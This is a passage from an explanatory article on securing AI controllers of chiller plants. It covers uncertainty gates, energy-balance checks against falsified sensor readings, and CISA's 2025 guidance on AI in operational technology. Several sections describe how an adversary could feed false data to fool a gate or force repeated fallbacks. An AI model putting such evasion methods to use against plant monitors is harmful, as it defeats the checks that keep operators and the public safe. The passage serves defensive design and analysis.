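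| Local interlock | Usually a dedicated switch on the machine | It reads the shared sensor, or doesn't cover the hazard |
| Operator review | What the operator can see | The screen shows only the falsified readings |

A rule against requesting water above 9 °C can be enforced whatever the sensors report, but enforcing a limit on the water's actual temperature requires an accurate thermometer. The on-site checks in Google's two-layer verification would therefore protect against faulty cloud software, but they could accept the same false temperature as the cloud if both relied on the same sensor.

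A balance check makes a lie harder to maintain because several instruments have to support it. In a chiller running steadily, the heat that leaves through the condenser should roughly equal the heat taken from the chilled water plus the electrical power of the compressor. Suppose 50 kilograms of water a second return from the building at 12 °C. The chiller really cools the water to 9 °C, but a false reading shows 7 °C. Multiplying flow, temperature drop and the heat capacity of water gives

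reported cooling: 50 × 4.19 × 5 = 1,048 kW
real cooling: 50 × 4.19 × 3 = 629 kW.

With the compressor drawing 130 kW, the false reading implies that the condenser is rejecting 1,178 kW, but the condenser's own meters show about 759 kW. This 419 kW gap is easy to detect. Even if ordinary meter errors require a tolerance of 60 kW, the check can detect a false supply temperature once it is wrong by about 0.3 °C.

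Urbina and colleagues point out that this approach fails if an adversary controls every sensor and actuator, because the adversary can then report exactly what the model expects while driving the plant into a different state. At least one instrument therefore has to stay out of the adversary's reach, such as a mechanical pressure switch wired directly to the compressor or a glass thermometer that someone reads on a daily round. Interlocks like the pressure switch usually protect the machine and not the process, so one may keep a chiller from destroying itself while the computer hall overheats.

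Switching to the fallback may not help either, because a conventional controller that receives a reading of 24 °C when the hall is at 29 °C will also cool it too little.

### When the adversary wants the fallback

An adversary can also try to cause false vetoes by feeding in false data that make a normal state look unfamiliar, so that the gate hands over control unnecessarily. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that earlier detectors treated altered but familiar images as unfamiliar, which caused many false alarms. Stoica and colleagues also tested this kind of attack. At the strongest setting, the best AUROC with ROSS was again about 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and 0.44 on CIFAR-100.

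The harm from forcing a fallback depends on what the fallback does. If a chiller plant draws 500 kW under conventional rules and 10% less under learned control, a day of forced fallback wastes 1,200 kWh. A sustained attack could erase the energy savings expected from the learned controller, but the building would stay cool. The same attack on a reactor that responds to every mismatch with an emergency shutdown would stop production.

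Repeated handovers can do more harm than one long one, because each may start or stop a chiller. If staff respond to repeated false alarms by raising the threshold or switching the gate off, the adversary has made missed vetoes easier to cause without touching the software.

Urbina and colleagues propose judging automatic responses by the effect of a false response, not just by the number of false alarms. In earlier work, some of the same researchers switched a process to open-loop control when they detected an attack on its sensors. The controller then ignored the measurements and estimated the plant's state from its own commands. They focused on ensuring that a switch triggered by a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. A gate's designer could apply the same test in a simulator by triggering the fallback at random moments, including the worst ones, and checking that the plant stays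 within all its limits.

A latch on the fallback would prevent repeated handovers. But a single false reading could then cause hours of lost savings, so the operator might use the latch only after repeated alarms and have someone check the instruments before restoring learned control.

### Official guidance and known incidents

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries, including the United States, published guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary and addresses operators of critical infrastructure. It doesn't discuss uncertainty gates by name, but several of its recommendations apply to them:

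- Set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when the AI system's performance or safety is inadequate.
- Limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.
- Train staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including their own senses.
- Include ways to bypass or replace the AI system in safety procedures and incident plans.
- Add false inputs and poisoned data to threat models, and log what the system receives and produces.
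- Compare the expected number of false alarms with how often real problems occur.

The guidance also warns that false alarms can cause needless downtime and distract operators, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment manually. Losing that skill matters if a gate hands control to operators when it blocks an action, because the fallback is less reliable when they are out of practice.

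CISA gives no numerical thresholds and no method for testing whether a gate's score is reliable. A threshold on the AI system's apparent performance could miss false data that make its performance look good. The advice about alternative sensors is more useful because it doesn't depend on the system's own readings. Google's 2018 controller and BCOOLER both acted without a person approving each action, a practice CISA advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit. CISA also prefers that operators send data out of the control network without giving outside systems lasting access, which would make it harder to run a plant from the cloud.

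Neither the guidance nor the studies by Urbina, Stoica and Balachandran describe a real incident in which someone deceived a plant's uncertainty gate or forced it into fallback. None of them is a register of incidents, so this is only weak evidence that no such incident has happened. Urbina and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges by changing their rotation speed, but it targeted conventional industrial controllers. A successful deception of a gate might be hard to recognise afterwards, because the log would show ordinary readings and a low score.
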